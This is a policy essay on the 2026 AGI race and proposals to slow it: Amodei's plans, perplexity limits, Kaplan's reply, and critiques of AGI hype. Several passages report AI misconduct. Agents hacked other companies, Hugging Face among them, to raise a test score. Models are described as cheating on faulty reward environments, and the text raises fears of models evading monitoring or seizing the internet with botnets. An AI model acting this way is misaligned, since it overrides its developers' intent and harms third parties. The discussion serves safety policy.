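Amodei's 2026 essay goes further than Anthropic's filing. He rejects the idea that AI policy should aim to "diffuse our technology stack around the world", a goal close to the White House's idea of winning. He thinks AI will probably become the main source of military and economic power, so he cares more about which governments have it than about whose products they buy.

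He proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making equipment and deny them to adversaries. Members would also defend one another and coordinate safety rules. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Ideally the whole world would eventually join, and the contest would end without anyone's defeat.

He would also accept slower releases at home. Independent testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. In effect, he wants to protect the lead mainly by restricting rivals' access to chips, which leaves some time for testing.

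Amodei also thinks a democratic victory wouldn't be enough. An elected government could use automated weapons or surveillance to entrench itself, so he would ban fully autonomous weapons at home and stop government agencies from buying people's data in bulk. He doesn't think companies can safely hold such power alone either. These limits strengthen the claim that a rival's victory would be worse, because without them an American government that abused AGI might not be much better. They also make the plan harder to carry out, since democracies would have to pass new limits on their own power within the few years he expects to have.

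The American government has moved partly in Amodei's direction. He welcomed an executive order by Trump as an incremental step towards a greater role for government in AI, though he wanted binding tests. Supporters of the race have not softened their language. The Washington Examiner's *America's AI race against China gets a boost* (2026) described the stakes that March as "nothing less than freedom itself".

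The two ideas of winning still conflict over chip exports. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China. Amodei wants Congress to tighten export controls, and called two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step. Selling chips to China makes sense if winning means that the world runs on American hardware, but it narrows the lead that Sullivan wanted to make as large as possible.

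## The case for slowing the race

Someone can believe that AGI is near, that several companies are racing to build it and that it matters who builds it first, and still think every company should slow down. On this view, the main danger is losing control of a powerful system, and hurrying makes that more likely whichever company is ahead. A company that slows down alone falls behind, so supporters want the competitors to slow down together. In 2026 leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic began to argue for this in public, while their companies kept releasing better models.

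### CERN and Davos

Hassabis hoped to avoid a race altogether by building AGI in something like CERN, where many countries pay for the same equipment and share the results. A single project would have no competitors, so its scientists could wait for safety research to catch up. They could still make a terrible mistake, and somebody would have to decide who controlled the AGI.

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei discussed the danger of AI speeding up its own development, in a session that the World Economic Forum later released as a podcast. Amodei expected companies to build models that were good at programming and AI research, then use them to build the next generation faster. He thought models might be doing most or all of a software engineer's work within 6 to 12 months, though chip manufacturing and training time would still slow the loop. Hassabis said "we're all working on"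 this loop, but he doubted that it could run without people yet and warned that a loop that did would carry risks. Amodei thought something could go wrong "if we're all racing and we go so fast that there's no guardrails".

The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, also asked about the "pecking order of the race". Hassabis, who was evidently still trying to lead the race despite his regret about it, replied that he had always been confident of getting back to the top of the leaderboards.

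### The calls for restraint

In June Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause AI development, loosely modeled on treaties covering intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading labs would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, didn't believe the call was genuine. He thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

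An incident at OpenAI that summer made the idea more urgent. While trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, some of its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He added that the companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

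By the end of July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, Amodei among them, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that followed. Critics accused the signatories of seeking rules that would favour their own companies and of being naive about China. They also pointed out that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that AI companies could stop themselves.

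On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model that led Brockman to declare the "AGI era". Its appeal for restraint came three days later, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". He wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI act as its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The same day, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a step towards the self-improvement that worried Pachocki. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes AI executives and researchers as urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint.

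### Amodei's plan and the six-week delay

Later that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, he thought a group of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

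He thought earlier calls for a pause had failed to explain what anyone would do with the time. The models of 2023 were too weak to behave like agents, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believed the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" and researchers used it well.

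His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support.
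3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated November 30, Amodei (2026) reported that the company had begun working with such evaluators. He also proposed laws that would impose similar duties on every frontier company. One of these laws would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then develop the technology first and the world would lose its benefits.

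Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to give it time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

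These steps fit awkwardly with Kaplan's argument that unilateral commitments made little sense, which he made that February when Anthropic dropped its rule about stopping. Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down even though its competitors had not stopped. It did so by choice, though, and no published rule obliges it to do so again.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Their two principles were that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that a company should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Unlike the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a careful rival, these limits would apply to everyone, including a company that believed it was ahead. But Altman and Brockman also called it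 "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and the education technologist Stephen Downes thought the proposal was a way of saying there are no limits.

They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose a model predicting two words gives the correct first word a probability of 1/2 and the correct second word a probability of 1/8. Its perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverses, √(2 × 8) = 4, so its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between four equally likely words. A better model that gives each correct word a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which is 1.39 for the weaker model and 0.69 for the better one. Real models predict tokens, which can be parts of words, but the calculation is the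 same.

Pachocki (2026) had argued for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22 and published OpenAI's own figures. The table uses those listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from them, assuming that the logarithms are natural and that each prediction is of one token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
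|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% |

OpenAI's models have recently been improving much faster on log-perplexity. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's results for 13 models on a collection of the company's own computer code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Even a small drop, from 0.76 to 0.70, would have taken almost three years at the old rate but would take less than five months at the new one.

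Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Developers would still have to agree on the limits, the milestones and the other measurements.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss "an excellent research tool" but saw three problems with using it as a limit.

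The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for solving problems or writing working code. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples, which use Anthropic's score for overall capability. GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so it would hit a limit sooner, although it scores 137 and o3 scores 149.

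OpenAI's history supports him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity, so most of the progress between them came from later stages of training. A limit set just below GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could cheat by raising a model's loss without weakening the model. Suppose a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/2, which is a log-perplexity of 0.69. Its developer then alters the training so that the probability falls to 1/20 for one token in ten. The log-perplexity rises to about 0.92, slightly worse than GPT-4's, although the model predicts the other nine tokens as well as before. If the affected tokens are mostly matters of style or spelling, the model may be just as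 useful.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that companies could game a limit on perplexity. They still think it would be harder to game than a rule that lets a company proceed once it has written a convincing argument that its model is safe, because a number is at least concrete.

The third problem is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning if they could do less pretraining. Kaplan thinks this could make models more likely to behave in ways that people don't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, which are simulated tasks with rewards, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. For instance, if an environment rewards a high test score no matter how the model gets it, the model may learn to cheat.

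Part of Kaplan's criticism applies only to a limit based on perplexity alone. Pachocki had also asked for other measurements, and according to Larsen and colleagues he acknowledged that his measure misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Kaplan would add three measures: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are more closely tied to the dangers but harder to reduce to one number that competitors would accept.

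In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that, among models anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as the capability of the best models overall. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's models behave the same way, a perplexity limit could at most reduce progress to about half its original speed, though the plausible range for that estimate is about a third to three-quarters. Ivanov isn't sure that they do, especially if companies responded to a limit by putting all their effort into the later stages of training. Halving the speed would still be a much larger change than any company has made alone.

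### Whether the companies mean it

In September Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. Curi and colleagues quote him as a check on the labs' warnings. OpenAI's record partly supports him, since in March 2025 it asked the White House for voluntary cooperation and protection from state AI laws. But it made that request well over a year before the Hugging Face incident, which could have changed its leaders' minds. Anthropic has a better defence because it supported transparency laws in several states, including New York.

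A company's willingness to make sacrifices is better evidence of its sincerity than its essays. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Publishing them is a real sacrifice, but it doesn't slow the company down.

Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities, but probably not by much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate of only two to three days, using a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can start training in January with better methods than it had in November.

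Amodei called the same delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was measuring it against a company's lead, while Lifland was measuring the extra time it gave the world to prepare. A company with a three-month lead that waits six weeks gives up almost half of it, even if the world gains only a few days. The delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will accept a competitive loss to act on its beliefs, but weak evidence that companies acting alone can give the world enough time to prepare.

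Anthropic's other new commitment may matter more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Lifland estimates that, if Anthropic kept doing this as progress accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. With the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants to make compulsory, the estimated delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. Repeated waits add up because each new model helps to build the next one. These estimates are medians from very uncertain forecasts.

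Some employees have decided that the companies' efforts are not enough. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, but he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

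The disagreement is about whether such people have more influence inside the companies or outside them. If they all leave, the companies may train the same models with fewer people willing to object. But Amodei believes recruitment changes companies' behaviour. He asks new employees to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those firms then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, well-known researchers who leave and explain why should also put pressure on the companies they left.

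### Obstacles to an agreement

An agreement to slow down is hard to keep because each company gains by breaking it while the others comply. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's temporary changes of pace in early September were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", which is possible only if outsiders can see what each company is doing. Amodei's answer is the embedded evaluators, whom he compares to supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

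Evaluators could confirm that a company had not started a large training run, but they would find it harder to judge what its researchers were doing. For example, an experiment on how a model reasons might help people monitor that model or build a stronger one. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the computing power that companies use to improve AI. They deliberately define this work too broadly, because companies would otherwise relabel it. This makes the limit harder to evade but also restricts some harmless research.

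Countries and companies outside the agreement are a bigger obstacle. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If they all delayed by six weeks, they would lose between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and if they delayed by the year or two he hopes to gain, they would lose all of it. He therefore also wants strict controls on chip exports, to slow China while American companies slow themselves.

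Lifland thinks this won't be enough, because making superintelligence safe will probably take many years and no American lead will last that long. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research, but only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing. Amodei puts less weight on a deal, though he welcomed a hotline that Washington and Beijing have set up for reporting AI incidents. Their disagreement depends largely on how long the safety research would take, which neither can know.

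Competition law is another difficulty, because rival companies that agree to delay products or limit what they make can look like a cartel, even if they do it for safety. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A law that set the same limits for everyone would solve most of this problem, since the companies would be obeying a rule, not making a private agreement. Until there is one, each company could adopt the same published limit on its own, which is how Kaplan describes OpenAI's proposal. That might be legally safer than a formal agreement, but it would leave each company free to drop the limit when a competitor got ahead.

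## The case that AGI is a story that serves those who tell it

Some critics, mostly scholars who study technology and society, think AGI is better understood as a story that benefits the companies telling it. They question an assumption shared by those who want to win the race to AGI and those who want to slow it, that there is something to race towards. They claim that AGI is too vague to guide research, that talk of it brings companies money, staff and political favours, and that it takes attention away from harm AI already does. Critics often treat these three claims as one, but each needs its own evidence, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the others.

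### A poor goal for research

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that scientists should give up AGI as their field's guiding aim. The 16 researchers, some of whom work at Google and Hugging Face, describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

1. Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
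2. Bad science: without a clear target, researchers can't design an experiment that could prove them wrong.
3. False neutrality: a definition looks technical but contains a judgement about which abilities matter.
4. Goal lottery: money, fashion or luck selects the goal, whatever its merits.
5. Generality debt: developers call a system "general" and put off deciding what it should be good at.
6. Exclusion: the people whose lives a system would change have no say in its purpose.

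To illustrate the second trap, suppose a team changes its model in a way that makes no real difference, then runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one test shows an improvement is 64 percent. If the team's goal is general intelligence, an improvement on any of the 20 can pass for progress, but if it had said beforehand which ability it wanted to improve, only one of those tests would count.

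"Generality" causes similar trouble. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that researchers may mean by it, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it accepts and its performance on material that was not in its training data. A system can improve on one of these and get worse on another. Ordinary words for mental abilities add to the confusion. One team took a model's skill at linking objects to their visual surroundings as evidence of "imagination". *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that describing programs in human terms helps create the misunderstandings that hype depends on.

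A better definition of AGI might answer this criticism, and Morris and colleagues tried to provide one with their grid of levels. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit them with bringing the disagreements into the open, and admit that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. But they think people like AGI because it gives the whole field a single goal, and they want the field to have many specific goals instead. They also doubt that any definition could strip "intelligence" of its flattering associations.

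These criticisms are more convincing about measurement than about motivation. Cancer researchers share a goal that covers hundreds of diseases, which does little harm because each laboratory works on something narrower. AI researchers can do the same. A vague goal becomes a serious problem when somebody has to decide whether a company has reached it, as under Microsoft's contract with OpenAI.

The dangers of advanced AI can be real even if "AGI" is a bad term. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the term almost useless but takes the risks seriously. She asks people to name the milestone they mean, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

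### How a promise can pay for itself

Vagueness can help a company that is looking for investors. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, which fades once people see what a product does, from what he calls deep hype, which promises to transform civilisation at some uncertain date, so hardly anyone can check it now. He contrasts AGI with insulin. A company that promises a better insulin will struggle to recover if the drug fails, because its promise was specific, while a company that promises AGI can talk about chatbots one year and curing diseases the next.

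He finds nine kinds of uncertainty in the statements of AGI's promoters. Four concern what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Promoters fill these gaps with what he calls "sociotechnical fictions", imagined technologies that sound real because scientists and engineers describe them.

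James O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, describes a prophecy that fulfils itself by attracting resources. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, adds the part played by government in a chapter on "AGI mythology". Together, the critics' accounts describe a loop:

1. A company promises AGI without saying exactly what it will be or when it will come.
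2. Investors can't rule it out, and the reward would be enormous, so they pay rather than risk missing it.
3. The company buys chips and hires researchers, and its models improve. The better models and the sheer size of the investment both make the promise look more credible.
4. Researchers and money leave other kinds of AI, so the alternatives weaken.
5. Governments begin to plan for AGI. They support data centres and hold back regulation, which makes the next investment safer.

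The second step requires very little belief. In April 2025, a group led by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of $300 billion. Ignoring the wait for a return, someone could justify that price if they thought OpenAI had a 1.5 percent chance of becoming worth $20 trillion and would otherwise be worth nothing. A vague promise is hard to refute, so it is hard to persuade investors that the chance is zero.

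The AGI story also came at a good time for investors, because it gave them a reason to keep spending. In the AI Now Institute's *AI Generated Business* (2024), Brian Merchant notes that rising interest rates had ended a long period of cheap money, and that Silicon Valley had not produced a truly popular new kind of product for years.

Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres, is the critics' main example of the fifth step. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) quote SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, who said at its launch beside President Trump in January 2025 that AGI was "coming very, very soon". Three months later, SoftBank led the investment in OpenAI. AI Now cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed worries about data centres' emissions because people were failing to solve climate change anyway and AI might solve it. AI Now calls AGI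 "the argument to end all other arguments" because it can be used to excuse almost any expense or harm.

Companies can also gain credibility from tools that have little to do with AGI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings, cites Emily Bender's objection that people point to the benefits of specific, well-designed tools to justify building "everything machines". A program that predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, is useful whether or not anyone builds AGI.

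The loop has two weak points. The first is that politicians can evidently hear the promise of AGI and still refuse to help the companies making it. In June 2025, Hanna and Bender also blamed promises of AGI for the House's attempt to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate rejected the moratorium a month later.

The more serious weakness is that the same loop would occur if the promise were true. A company that promises a railway raises money, lays some track, points to the track and raises more, and the government then plans towns along the route. This sequence does not show whether the trains will run. AI Now cites a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent $1 billion on a Strategic Computing Initiative, partly from fear that Japan would dominate AI. The initiative failed even by its own standards. Ambition and rivalry can therefore fund a failure, but whether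 they have done so this time depends on what the AI systems turn out to be able to do.

O'Sullivan writes that since the middle of the 20th century, people have kept predicting human-level AI in a couple of decades, which is near enough to justify spending and far enough away to avoid blame. He treats this as a sign of an empty promise. The pattern fits the early history better than it fits recent forecasts. In June 2025, Hassabis expected AGI around 2030, and he has since moved that date earlier. Amodei's date has slipped only slightly.

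### Whether AGI distracts from present harms

O'Sullivan also makes the fullest case that AGI is a distraction. People who debate whether a future machine might wipe out humanity, he argues, aren't discussing the workers in Amazon's warehouses, where software already dictates their movements, or the poorly paid people who watch videos of abuse to teach AI to filter them out. He thinks this suits the companies, because a government that fears extinction needs their expertise but could regulate warehouses without it.

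*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) applies the argument to this year's alarm about AI. It holds that fear of losing control of AI pushes aside questions about who owns data and who profits, and can justify rules that protect the most powerful companies. But it also describes strikes, copyright lawsuits and campaigns against data centres, which show that many people still pay attention to present harms.

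Experiments on public attention suggest the same. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction, and the catastrophic headlines did not reduce their worry about immediate harms.

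Seeing a few headlines is much less exposure than following years of news, and worry is only one kind of attention. Distraction could still affect legislators, who have limited time, and research funders, who have limited money. As evidence, O'Sullivan cites President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which put its firmest duties on developers of the largest models, and Britain's creation of a taskforce for extreme risks. But he concedes that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms, and the British taskforce's successor also works on bias and misuse. He doesn't show that any government dropped a labour or privacy law to focus on AGI.

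The critics also have to explain why a hypothetical danger should be left for later. In 2023 the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* replies with an ordinary principle of risk management: the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This doesn't settle how regulators should divide their time, but it means that calling a risk speculative isn't enough to dismiss it.

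### The critics' own predictions

The critics accuse companies of presenting the future as inevitable. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) found something similar among the critics. It compares one manifesto from each of three camps: *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction; *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where Hanna is director of research. The comparison covers the future each text imagines, the social values behind it, the role it gives to science and technology, and how much, in its view, people can still change.

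| Text | Where things are heading | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2025 | Superintelligence disempowers or kills everyone | Build an international "off switch" for its development |
| Andreessen, 2023 | Technology and free markets bring abundance | Keep regulators and pessimists out of the way |
| DAIR, 2022 | Technology deepens existing inequalities | Give affected communities control, including the right to refuse a system |

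Oldenburg and Papyshev concluded that all three present the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the recommended remedy. That seems a little unfair to DAIR, which insists that people can decide not to build something. Three documents are also a small sample of three large movements.

They find similar assumptions in the AI policies of several governments but admit it is unclear whether the ideas got there through lobbying, the media or some other route. The critics' loop depends on these ideas reaching policy. They do cite one reason this step might be hard to reverse. Bareis and Katzenbach, who studied policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, described a "lock-in" in which investments must produce returns and promises must be fulfilled.

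### The retreat from the word in 2025

Several companies began to avoid the term AGI, which suggests that it is not simply a good sales pitch. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Schmidt said in April 2025 that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by August was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, both called AGI overhyped.

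Three large companies chose new names.

| Company | New name | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Personal superintelligence | AI that helps each person pursue their own goals |
| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | Very capable AI with limited autonomy, mostly for particular fields such as medicine |
| Amazon | Useful general intelligence | Reliable agents that support human judgement instead of replacing it |

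Digitpatrox's *Even the AI companies are tired of talking about AGI*, a repost of an article from The Verge, counts Anthropic's "powerful AI" as part of the same rebranding, but Amodei was already using that name in October 2024. The companies also did not drop the term "AGI" entirely. Hassabis kept using it, OpenAI kept it in its mission statement, and the Amazon scientist who explained the new name in *Useful General Intelligence* (Perszyk, 2025) worked at a laboratory called the Amazon AGI SF Lab.

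Some of the names did describe different goals. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, dated July 30, Mark Zuckerberg contrasted his plan with those of rivals who wanted to automate "all valuable work", an aim close to the one in OpenAI's Charter. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) rejected "narratives about a race to AGI" on behalf of Microsoft, where he now runs AI development. He wanted specialised systems that would be easier to control. But he also wrote that his team should be the best place in the world to build AI, "bar none". He published the essay nine days after a new contract with OpenAI freed Microsoft to pursue AGI itself. Fortune (2025) called the industry's talk of superintelligence "better marketing than science".

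Goldman attributes the retreat mainly to disappointment, especially with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in early August. The dates don't quite fit, because Zuckerberg's letter came out the week before, and Altman had already said in June that it mostly "doesn't matter" what AGI is, according to AI Magazine (2025). GPT-5 probably encouraged others to drop a term that Altman, its best-known promoter, was already dropping. Gizmodo suspected that the real reason was the limits of language models, but progress in 2026 has made that less plausible.

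Altman's own reason was that the term was vague. In June he said that even the same person often defines AGI differently at different times. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, said people's definitions were so far apart that the difficulty of the problem "varies by factors of a trillion". They were right, but the term was already vague in 2018, when it was helping OpenAI to recruit. The vagueness became more awkward as models came closer to meeting some of the definitions and contracts came to depend on them. Vagueness also doesn't explain the choice of "superintelligence", which is no easier to measure.

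Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, told Goldman that Altman was trying to avoid regulation while building ever more powerful models. He said it was smarter for companies to discuss AGI "in private with their investors", and compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug.

The motive Tegmark alleged is plausible, since a public that had heard years of warnings about AGI might well demand laws against it. But he gave no direct evidence, and dropping the word would have been a poor defence against regulation. Biden's order, which Trump had revoked by then, applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whatever their developers called them. OpenAI had also used the word to argue against regulation, as in Lehane's appeal to the White House that March.

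*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that Amodei and Altman criticise grandiose talk about AGI, or distance themselves from it, and then make grand predictions that sound more reasonable as a result. Amodei's "country of geniuses" fits this description. But an honest person who disliked hype and still expected enormous changes would write in much the same way.

By the summer of 2026, AI leaders had again abandoned modest language. Altman said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which technological change runs beyond human prediction, and Musk had been saying the same since January, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). A company hiding its ambitions from regulators probably would not have chosen that word. The retreat of 2025 looks more like a response to one term's poor reception that year than a lasting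 change of strategy.

### What survives the progress of 2026

People who profit from a claim can still be right. When a roofer says a roof needs replacing, the sensible response is to get a second opinion, not to assume the roof is sound. The critics have shown why the companies' word isn't enough, which is a good reason to want independent tests.

Several founders also believed in AGI before there was much money in it. Belsunces Gonçalves himself records that in 2011, three years before Google bought DeepMind, Legg forecast a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028. So Legg probably didn't invent the idea to attract billions, though Goertzel openly hoped that the term would help him raise funds. But the loop can work without anyone lying. If investors give the most money to the most confident founders, sincere believers will end up running the largest companies even if their confidence is mistaken.

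The critics' weakest assumption was that the promise of AGI had little technical basis. AI Now wrote in 2025 that the mythology of AGI masked "the shallowness of today's AI models". It cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves described AGI as not technically feasible and said that deep hype often leads to no tangible progress. Since then, AI models have produced major results in mathematics and begun to speed up the research used to build their successors, so "shallow" is no longer a fair description. The surveyed researchers may still have been right about scaling alone, because developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

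The charge that AGI is a vague term still holds despite all this, and progress has strengthened it. When models were weak, almost everyone agreed that they weren't AGI. By September 2026, Brockman had announced the "AGI era" while Hassabis still thought AGI was years away.

The claim about money still explains how companies paid for their models, but it is no longer a reason to dismiss the models, because the money bought real abilities. O'Sullivan's self-fulfilling prophecy has partly come true. His remaining objection is that it was undemocratic for a small number of executives and investors to choose which kind of AI to build while the public had little say. That objection becomes more urgent as the models improve.

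The claim about distraction has weakened the most. The experiments count against it as an account of public opinion, and it is now harder to separate present harms sharply from hypothetical ones. The Hugging Face break-in did actual damage, and it happened because AI agents acted in a way nobody had intended. A law that made developers report and prevent such incidents would address both a present harm and a feared one.

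## Whether anyone can tell that AGI has arrived

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally thought AGI was here. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the same without hedging. If AGI is a recognisable finish line, someone should have been able to check these claims. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each published a description of their goal, outside researchers had proposed tests with pass marks, and OpenAI had released dozens of scores for the new model.

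### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman qualified almost everything he said. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a New Stack report quoted by Siegler, and thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Abdullahi quotes his plainest statement, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But he left it "up to the reader to decide" whether Astra qualified, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

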